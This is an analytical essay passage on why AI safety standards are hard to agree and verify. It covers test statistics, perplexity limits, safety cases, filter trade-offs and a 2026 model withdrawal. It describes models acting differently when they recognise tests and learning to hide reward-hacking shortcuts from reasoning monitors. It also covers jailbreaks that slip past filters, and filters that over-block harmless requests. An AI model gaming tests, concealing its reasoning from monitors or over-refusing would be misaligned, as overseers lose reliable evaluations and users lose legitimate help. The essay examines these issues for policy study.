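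Simcoe gathered 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. For each group he calculated what he called a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organisations on its mailing list with commercial internet addresses. Commercial groups might have had harder technical problems than academic ones, so he used a second kind of IETF document as a control. These documents go through the same publication process and often come from the same working groups, but they carry no official endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them.

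Standards took 774 days on average, and the unendorsed documents took 595. The gap widened as commercial participation rose. The main comparison covered 773 standards and 393 unendorsed documents. In it, each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time for a standard. At that rate, the 30-point rise over the period would account for about eight months. Estimates from other methods with the same control ranged from 5.4 to 12.3 days per point.

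The effect was largest for standards close to users' applications, where companies were inventing new products, and about zero for data routing, where the main standards were already in place. Proposals with an academic or non-profit author also took about five months longer, relative to the control documents. Simcoe attributes this to such authors having less to trade. Unlike a large company, a university usually can't offer to license a patent or give way on another committee.

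In Simcoe's model, unlike a pure war of attrition, members can make concessions and the technology improves while they argue, so some delay is worthwhile. Delay becomes excessive only when the winner gains more than the others and members lose something by making concessions. The data fit that account, but they don't show whether the slower standards were better, and Simcoe did not estimate how much the delay harmed internet users. If commercial interest made the standards more complicated but not the unendorsed documents, part of the effect would not come from holding out.

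AI committees may face similar conflicts. A company that already has a strong filter gains if the standard requires filters, while a competitor that cleans its training data instead would have to add one. But the IETF's members needed common standards for their products to work together, which gave them a reason to finish. A dispute over an AI safety rule could last longer because companies can keep selling their products while they argue.

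### Agreement on words

Members who wait may not know what they disagree about, because a shared word can hide the disagreement. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the British philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people can use terms such as "art", "democracy" and "social justice" in different ways, each with good arguments, with no prospect of settling which use is right.

Gallie held that such a concept must express approval of an achievement with several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders. Its meaning must be open to change as circumstances change, and each side must know that others dispute its use. Gallie added that the rival users must trace the concept back to an example whose authority they all accept, and that their competition should plausibly help to sustain or develop what the example achieved. Without something like that common origin, people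 may be using one word for different things.

"Safe AI" meets several of these conditions. Almost everyone uses "safe" as praise, and one person may care most about mass-casualty weapons while another cares most about a chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers. It is less clear that people share an original example of a safe AI system. "Fair" may fit the conditions better. Roberts and Ziosi, who studied fairness standards for language models, conclude that no universal formula can make a model fair, because people disagree about what fair treatment is and the answer varies with context. Discrimination laws also differ between countries, and a model can spread harmful stereotypes without breaking any of them.

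A committee can define "safe" for its own purposes as passing a particular test, without solving the philosophical problem. Engineers can use that definition, but a member who objected to the broader idea may now object to the test. Not every argument about a word is an essential contest in Gallie's sense. If two members disagree because one thinks "audit" includes a visit to the company's offices, a definition can settle the matter quickly.

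The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), examined how people who disagree on fundamental questions make decisions together. They may agree on a general principle but not on what it requires, as when the drafters of a constitution guarantee free speech and leave judges to decide what that covers. The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration reached much the same kind of agreement.

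Sunstein was more interested in agreement on a particular result among people with different reasons for wanting it. One person might protect an endangered species out of duty to nature, another because it could yield a medicine. Similarly, a standards committee member worried about commercial theft and another worried about terrorism could both vote to encrypt a model's weights. They don't have to agree on which danger is worse, or give up any deeply held belief.

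This works best for decisions that serve both purposes equally well. Once the committee asks how strong the protection must be, the members' reasons matter again, because a defence that stops a dishonest employee may not stop a foreign intelligence service. Sunstein accepted that agreements without a full theory can leave inconsistent or unjust results in place, and that people sometimes have to argue about the underlying principles. A committee should therefore check whether its members would give the same answer in a specific case. Members who agree on the case can write a requirement even if they disagree on the theory, but agreeing on the theory alone doesn't give them one.

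### Why standards get agreed anyway

Organisations regularly publish standards, so none of these obstacles is decisive. One remedy is to trade across issues. A government that gives way on the format of incident reports could get its preferred definition of a serious incident in return. Each side then wins outright on one issue, and *All or Nothing* (Urpelainen, 2009) explains why this can be better than splitting the difference on both. Each government wants to export its domestic standard, and a blend of two incompatible designs may work badly for everyone. In the paper's illustration, dividing the prize equally gives each side a value of ¼, while a fair lottery for the whole prize gives each an expected value of ½.

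Urpelainen finds that a deal linking issues cannot leave either party worse off in a two-party negotiation, but can leave some parties worse off in a larger group without a unanimity rule. Simcoe's results suggest that academics and non-profit groups would have less to offer in such a deal, even on a committee that invited them to represent the public.

Members can also settle on an option because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) called these options focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Two people who have to meet in New York but can't talk beforehand may both go to Grand Central Station at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. An existing security standard can be a focal point for AI companies if they all already know it, and so can a dominant firm. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM may once have had this position in computing,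 in which case rivals would have given way at once. Settling on a focal point saves time, but it may not be the best option.

Members who cannot agree on one standard may be able to keep several and use converters between them, as travelers use adapters for different plugs. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, list converters among the alternatives to a negotiated standard, along with following a leader and letting each user decide. A document that matches one AI standard's requirements to another's could spare companies some duplicate paperwork, but it could not reconcile a standard that permits the release of a model with one that forbids it.

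For standards that limit harm to others, liability can change whether cheating is worthwhile. Suppose a company that ignores the standard has a 10% chance of having to pay damages of 20, an expected cost of 2. In the compliance table above, cheating while the other company complies is then worth 2 instead of 4, and cheating when both cheat is worth −1 instead of 1. Complying becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. A fine or a lost contract with the same expected cost would have the same effect. But if the chance of getting caught falls to 2%, the expected cost is only 0.4 and cheating is again the better choice.

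Large buyers can apply the same pressure through their orders, as Buthe notes in *Standards for Global Markets* (2010). A buyer that names one standard also settles which one to use, at least for companies that want its business. Governments can go further by setting a deadline. In Farrell and Simcoe's account, an agency might accept whatever standard the industry agrees on by a certain date and choose one itself if the industry can't agree. The threat speeds up agreement only if companies believe it, and a company has a reason to let the deadline pass if it expects the agency to choose that company's proposal.

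No agency can impose a common standard on countries. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards, but as Roberts and Ziosi explain, a government can depart from a standard that it considers ineffective or inappropriate for its aims. In Krasner's cases, power determined the outcome. Urpelainen suggests acting before each country has built institutions around its own rules and the rules have become harder to change. His evidence is a case study of chemical testing at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Members agreed to accept one another's test data, an area where their domestic systems were compatible or easy to adjust. They failed to agree on accepting one another's notifications from companies that make and sell chemicals, because their domestic rules had already diverged.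 By that reasoning, AI standards should be easiest to align on matters that the major powers have not yet regulated, which excludes the refusal tests already in China's generative AI standard.

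## Why does testing not settle how safe is safe enough?

Suppose a committee has chosen a filter to block questions about weapons, and a laboratory finds that 3 of 10,000 dangerous test requests got past it. One member suspects a counting error, which is a dispute of fact, and the laboratory can run the test again. Another accepts the count but points out that no terrorist would write requests like these, so the dispute is about measurement. A third trusts both the count and the test but still thinks 3 in 10,000 is too many. More testing won't change that member's mind, because this is a disagreement about values, specifically how much risk people should have to live with and in return for what benefits.

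Real arguments combine all of these with predictions. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the premises behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they differ on how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Definitions and values mattered more in the debate about AI companions.

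Podcast guests left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual ones, so a dispute about values can easily be mistaken for a technical one. These percentages are only a rough guide to what happens on a standards committee, because software inferred the unstated premises and the guests were not negotiating a text.

### What a clean record can prove

The easiest factual question is how often a control fails. Say a laboratory sends *n* dangerous requests to a filter, which blocks them all. Let *p* be the chance that any one request gets through, and assume that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

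(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The laboratory needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. If one request gets through, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the laboratory needs about 474,000 trials. A perfect score on the 300 questions in China's generative AI standard would show only that the failure rate on questions of that kind is probably below 1%. Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high for a popular service, because if users sent it a million dangerous requests a day, about ten would get through.

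A computer can easily send 300,000 short questions, but if each trial took an expert an hour, that many would take about 150 years of full-time work. For the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined whether anyone could justify confidence that a system is this dependable before it enters service. They showed that someone who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, should expect only an even chance of another 1,000 hours without one. Engineers usually know more than that, such as how carefully a team wrote the software or how earlier versions performed. Littlewood and Strigini found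 that this evidence helps but falls far short of justifying such confidence.

A mathematical proof would avoid the need for so many trials. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, formal verification can give guarantees that testing cannot. But it is hard to apply to large systems, and it often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. For example, nobody has a formula for "gives no real help with a weapon", whereas engineers can write one for "the drone never touches the ceiling".

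### Why AI trials are not independent

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but attackers deliberately choose requests unlike those in the trials. If a filter misses every request written in a particular cipher, but only one in ten million ordinary requests uses it, a random sample of 300,000 has a 97% chance of containing no requests in that cipher. An attacker who discovers that the cipher works can get through every time and post the jailbreak online for anyone to use. The filter's failure rate then depends on what attackers know, which can change quickly.

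Even without an attacker, trials may not be independent. If a laboratory produces its 300,000 requests by rewording 300 originals a thousand times each, and a filter that catches one version usually catches the others, the results may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials. The bound on the failure rate would then be closer to 1 in 100 than 1 in 100,000.

A committee must also decide what counts as one trial. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. A test made up of single questions would not detect this.

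The bound applies only to the version of the model that was tested. A developer that retrains the model, connects it to the web or rewrites its instructions has a different system. Repeating the full test for each monthly update would take 3.6 million trials a year. Earlier results still have some value if two versions are much alike, but someone has to argue that they are.

Models that can recognise tests, an ability developers call evaluation awareness, create a harder problem. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30,000 of the 300,000 trials then provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises to 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, even a perfect record sets no bound on failures in real use. Developers rarely know what share of tests a model recognises.

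AI models appear to be getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi's review of the safety report on Google's model of that name, noted much higher evaluation awareness than before, with mixed evidence on how much it affected the results. Anthropic's test results are hard to interpret for the same reason. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives scores from the company's automated tests for misalignment, where lower is better: 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. The larger model may behave better, or it may be better at spotting a test, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

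### When a better score hides worse behaviour

Even a large, realistic test can measure the wrong thing. In an example from Anthropic that Ryan reports, a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test of refusals but leave a person in crisis without support. The company recommends measuring refusals of harmless requests as well as compliance with harmful ones. It also warns that results can change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, or merely reorder the answer choices.

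A score can also improve because the model has learned to hide what the test looks for. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a model sometimes games a task instead of doing it properly, and mentions some of these shortcuts in its reasoning. If the developer then trains it with a penalty for each shortcut it mentions, the model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by leaving them out of the text.

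An AI model might take 30 shortcuts and mention 20 of them. If it then learned only to leave out the mentions, it might still take 30 shortcuts but mention just 5. Counting mentions would suggest a 75% improvement, even though the number of hidden shortcuts had risen from 10 to 25.

A standard that limited how often a model's reasoning mentions shortcuts would reward this kind of training. thezvi's review notes that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that it does worse on hard tasks as a result, which is some reassurance.

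Uncertainty about a score can also be too wide for a threshold to work. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the testing organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. If a standard had required extra controls for models above 24 hours, people who thought the model needed those controls and people who thought it didn't could both have cited this estimate. Adding harder tasks would narrow the interval only until a later model solved those too.

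### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does not depend on any set of tasks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends that developers compare models and set common limits on them based partly on how well the models predict text.

Before each new token, which is a word or part of a word, a language model gives every possible token a probability. To calculate perplexity, researchers take text that the model did not see in training and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then average the negative logarithms:

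log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens. This average is also called the loss, and raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. Lower values of both are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

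On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become more aware of tests. He argues that a measure of prediction such as log-perplexity stays informative even when models have mastered every existing benchmark. Developers would agree not to cross a limit on this measure until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

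On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed people. Their proposal, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, would allow the limits to rise as safety methods improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for these limits. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. In the same article, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief objects that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable.

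Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most fundamental is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems and completing tasks, which can make it far more capable without changing its loss.

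Kaplan used OpenAI's models to illustrate this. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家 report the comparison, in which the capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
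| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog thezvi, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

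Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond to a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, explains that a company could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. The limit could also increase risk if a company stayed within it and put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan considers that stage more likely to produce unintended behaviour, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

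Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer could game a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to tokens that do occur. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then make a sudden leap in capability if someone lifted or broke it. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a flawed limit would still slow development and developers could amend it.

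The two companies disagree less than some headlines suggest. Pachocki had already said that perplexity handles comparisons between laboratories and gains outside pretraining poorly, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would add a capability score taken after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These also require judgement. For example, Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction under human supervision, so someone has to decide what counts as "most".

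Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but they don't show that loss is useless as one measure among several. They also can't show where any limit should be, so two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether o3 was too capable to release.

### Putting a price on risk

Some decisions depend on probabilities that no test can measure. Suppose a control costs $50 million and would reduce the chance of a $100 billion loss. It breaks even if it cuts that chance by 0.05 percentage points ($50 million divided by $100 billion).

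Suppose a filter costs $50 million and is meant to prevent a $100 billion loss. One assessor estimates that it reduces the chance of the loss by 0.01 percentage points, so its expected benefit is $10 million, a fifth of its cost. Another estimates a reduction of 1 percentage point, so the expected benefit is $1 billion, 20 times the cost. Both may have read the same test results, because a test can show how often the filter stops a dangerous request, but not how many people would attempt an attack or find help elsewhere. By the rule of three, ruling out even a 1% chance of the loss per release with 95% confidence would take about 300 comparable releases without one.

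People could agree on the probability and still disagree about the control. If both assessors settled on 0.04 percentage points, the expected benefit would be $40 million, so the $50 million control would fail a strict comparison of costs and benefits. But many people pay more for home insurance than they expect to get back, because they could not cope with losing the house. A committee member who thinks about catastrophes the same way could reasonably support the control.

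It also matters whose losses count. If the developer would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion of the $100 billion loss, the control would break even for the developer only if it reduced the risk by 2.5 percentage points. At an agreed reduction of 1 point, the control would be worth $20 million to the developer and $1 billion to society as a whole. The developer could therefore read the evidence correctly and still refuse to pay for the control.

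Even a small risk may be unacceptable if it is imposed on people who did not choose it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggests that a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 is about the most that a worker should face. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them for society's benefit. The same level of risk can therefore be tolerable for a plant's workers but not for the people who live next to it.

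A user might knowingly choose an AI chatbot with weak filters and accept the personal risk of bad medical advice. That user cannot accept the risk of a biological attack on behalf of everybody else. A government has a better claim to accept that risk for its own citizens, but an epidemic would spread to other countries. According to NDTV Profit, Altman has said that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. That leaves open whether "society" means one country's voters, several governments or some wider group.

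How safe is safe enough also depends on context. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one place and a serious failure in another. A robot that spills water in a laboratory makes a mess, but the same spill in the home of a person who needs assistance may cause an injury. A single pass mark would be too strict for the laboratory or too lax for the home.

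### Safety cases and the missing criterion

One response to the limits of testing is to make developers argue that their systems are safe instead of reporting a score. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made operators of offshore oil and gas installations produce safety cases after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

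A safety case for a chatbot might begin with the claim that releasing it would add less than a certain amount to the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack. The developer would then break this into smaller claims, each needing its own evidence: that the model gives novices little useful help, that the filter blocks most of the help the model could give, and that staff would detect and close a new jailbreak within a day. The developer would also have to explain why results from the old version apply to the new one, and why the results are not due to the model having recognised the tests.

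*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer can make for a model's safety. The developer can argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. For very advanced systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that people have reason to trust. The first argument is usually the easiest to test, but it becomes unavailable as models improve. The others depend more on tests that a capable model might recognise as tests.

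This format helps with disputes about fact and measurement because a reviewer can point to the exact step that fails. It can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Larsen and colleagues consider a promise to write a viable safety case easier to game than a perplexity limit, which at least gives a definite number.

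But reviewers still have to judge a sound argument against a criterion for acceptable risk. Suppose a safety case convinces two reviewers that a release would add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If one tolerates an added risk of 1 in 10,000 and the other only 1 in a million, the first will approve the release and the second will reject it, even though both accept the safety case. Defenders of safety cases can reply that reviewers don't need a number to reject bad reasoning, and that they can at least use the case to find where they disagree. Those are real benefits, but reviewers still need a criterion to decide when to accept a strong case.

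OpenAI's proposal also leaves open how safe is safe enough. Developers would have to show that "sufficient safeguards" were in place before passing each threshold, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, and the company concedes that interpreting such standards will require "some degree of judgment". Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to attack one another's safety cases to find flaws, but that agreement would not settle which safeguards are sufficient.

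## How hard should a released model be to misuse?

A developer can almost always make a model harder to misuse by making it less useful, so a promise of "sufficient safeguards" means little until someone decides how much usefulness to give up. The options depend on how the developer releases the model. A developer that hosts the model can check every exchange, because customers send their requests to computers it controls. It loses that control if it publishes the weights.

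### Safeguards on a hosted model

Developers build some protection into the model itself by rewarding it during training for declining dangerous requests. These refusals work wherever the model runs, but no training covers every way of asking, and jailbreaks exploit the gaps.

The developer can add filters, which are smaller AI systems that read the questions and answers and stop an exchange that looks dangerous. It can retrain a filter without changing the model. It can also search stored conversations for patterns of misuse that can't be seen in any single request, though this gives users somewhat less privacy. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, partly for this purpose.

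Account checks address a different problem, which is that a request's wording often doesn't reveal its purpose. A hospital's security team and an extortionist might both ask a model to find flaws in the same hospital software. A developer can ask customers to prove who they are and what they do, close the accounts of those who misuse the model, and reserve some abilities for organisations it has vetted. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic explains that it offers one underlying model in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strict filters for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser filters, and organisations in those fields can apply to use it.

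Developers combine trained refusals with filters because each sometimes fails. If refusals alone would stop 95% of dangerous requests and a filter alone would stop 99%, only 5 in 10,000 would get through both, provided the two fail independently. But wording that gets past the refusals may get past the filter too.

### What a filter costs

Suppose a model receives a million requests, 100 of them malicious, and its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the others. The filter stops 99 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones. About 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless, so a developer that closed an account after every block would mostly punish innocent customers.

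The developer can adjust how suspicious the filter is. The other two settings in this table are also invented:

| Setting | Malicious requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests that get through | Number of legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | about 1,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 1 | 9,999 |
| Strict | 99.9% | 5% | 0.1 on average | 49,995 |

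Moving from the loose filter to the middle one blocks about 1,000 more legitimate requests for each extra malicious request it stops, and moving from the middle filter to the strict one blocks about 44,000 more. All three filters could be called "robust", so a standard that used only that word would not help a developer choose among them.

The right setting depends on the expected harm. If each wrongful block costs a user $1 in lost time, the strict setting costs about $44,000 for each extra malicious request it stops. That is worth paying if the request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a $100 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 million. If the request is for a scam email that would do $500 of damage on average, even the middle setting costs too much.

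### Fable's filters in practice

Anthropic's figures for Fable show this trade-off in a real product. At launch, the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on wrongful ones. The figure also counts sessions, not requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering a filter, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

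The filters also affect some users more than the average suggests. A lawyer might never trigger them, but at launch they caught almost every question about biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A journalist for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and got the weaker model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). Anthropic defended the filters by saying that useful and dangerous biology can look alike. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists had to isolate toxic components of snake venom.

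The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that critics were comparing Fable with the wrong alternative, because Anthropic would not have released the model without strict filters. Users would then have had Opus for every request instead of about 5% of them. This is a good argument for releasing Fable with a clumsy filter, but not for keeping that filter once a better one exists.

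Anthropic improved the filter in August, cutting biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, although virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If the two biology figures are comparable and Fable 5.1 kept the August filter, biology blocks have fallen to about 9% of their level at launch.

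A filter can block fewer requests because it has become more accurate or because the developer now permits more. Both happened with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on that model, explains that Anthropic now lets everyone use it to search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic still blocks searches of finished programs, because attackers more often have only the finished program. The filter also became less likely to interrupt defensive work such as repairing a known flaw.

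The evidence that safeguards resist misuse is encouraging but limited. Before the June launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. For Fable 5.1, the testing company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, whose answers could serve good or bad ends. The attacker got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Even if real attackers behaved like the automated one, zero successes in 100 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of three.

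Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1's trained refusals without the filters. Accessed directly through the API, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused no benign ones. In the consumer app, where Anthropic adds written safety instructions, it gave harmless responses to 99.53% of harmful requests but refused 0.34% of benign ones. The instructions cut harmful responses to about a tenth of the level seen through the API.

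Even these numbers depend on what counts as harm. In one case, the model declined to give a drug dose for injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict and flags this kind of detail even in answers that discourage drug use. A public health worker might grade the same answer as a success.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first major use of export controls directly on AI models rather than on chips or other hardware. The government had issued an executive order on AI innovation and security ten days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check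 its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

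Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. The company argued that applying that standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, because nobody can yet build a model that resists all jailbreaks. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

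A defender of the order could reply that a bypass found within days might be the first of many, and that officials needed time to find out. Anthropic could retrain its filter during a pause, but nobody could have undone an attack. The disagreement was partly about how strong the filter had to be. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it thought Amazon's technique had only got requests of that kind through. Someone who expects a filter to stop everything it is set to block would count the same result as a failure.

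On 26 June the government let a group of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained unavailable, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign that officials were still wary of releasing the technology widely, even with Anthropic's limits. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because only vetted organisations could use it. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

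The published terms do not set an overall level of protection. Anthropic says its retrained filter blocks more than 99% of attempts at the one technique in Amazon's report. That figure does not cover other techniques, and Anthropic does not present it as a government requirement. According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter ending the controls listed three undertakings, none of which includes a number: Anthropic would detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and report malicious activity.

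According to Anthropic, researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But the new filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The next developer to face such an order would learn little from this settlement about how strong its filter has to be or how many legitimate requests it may block.

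The episode also raised the question of who should decide which customers get access to a model. OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

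After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft of a scale it is developing with partners to rate cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. An assessor scores how much a jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. The scale could help a government and a company agree on how serious a discovery is, but they would still have to agree on the level at which a developer must withdraw its model.

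### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. A filter is a separate program, so people who run the model on their own computers can leave it out. The developer can't see their conversations or cut off their access. Trained refusals remain in the model, but users can remove them with further training. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the old copies. Anyone who steals a hosted model's weights can avoid the safeguards in the same ways.

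Before release, the developer can still keep dangerous material out of the training data or hold back a particular ability. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5.2, though for a different purpose. It limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, and found that related abilities such as coding did not suffer. Someone with the weights could try to train a missing ability back in, but would need suitable data and expertise.

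The main argument for restriction is that releasing a model's weights can't be undone. Anthropic changed Fable's filters several times in five months, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them, as it learned how people used the model. A developer that publishes weights has to get the decision right the first time, for users it will never know. If it underestimates what the model can do, it can only warn people.

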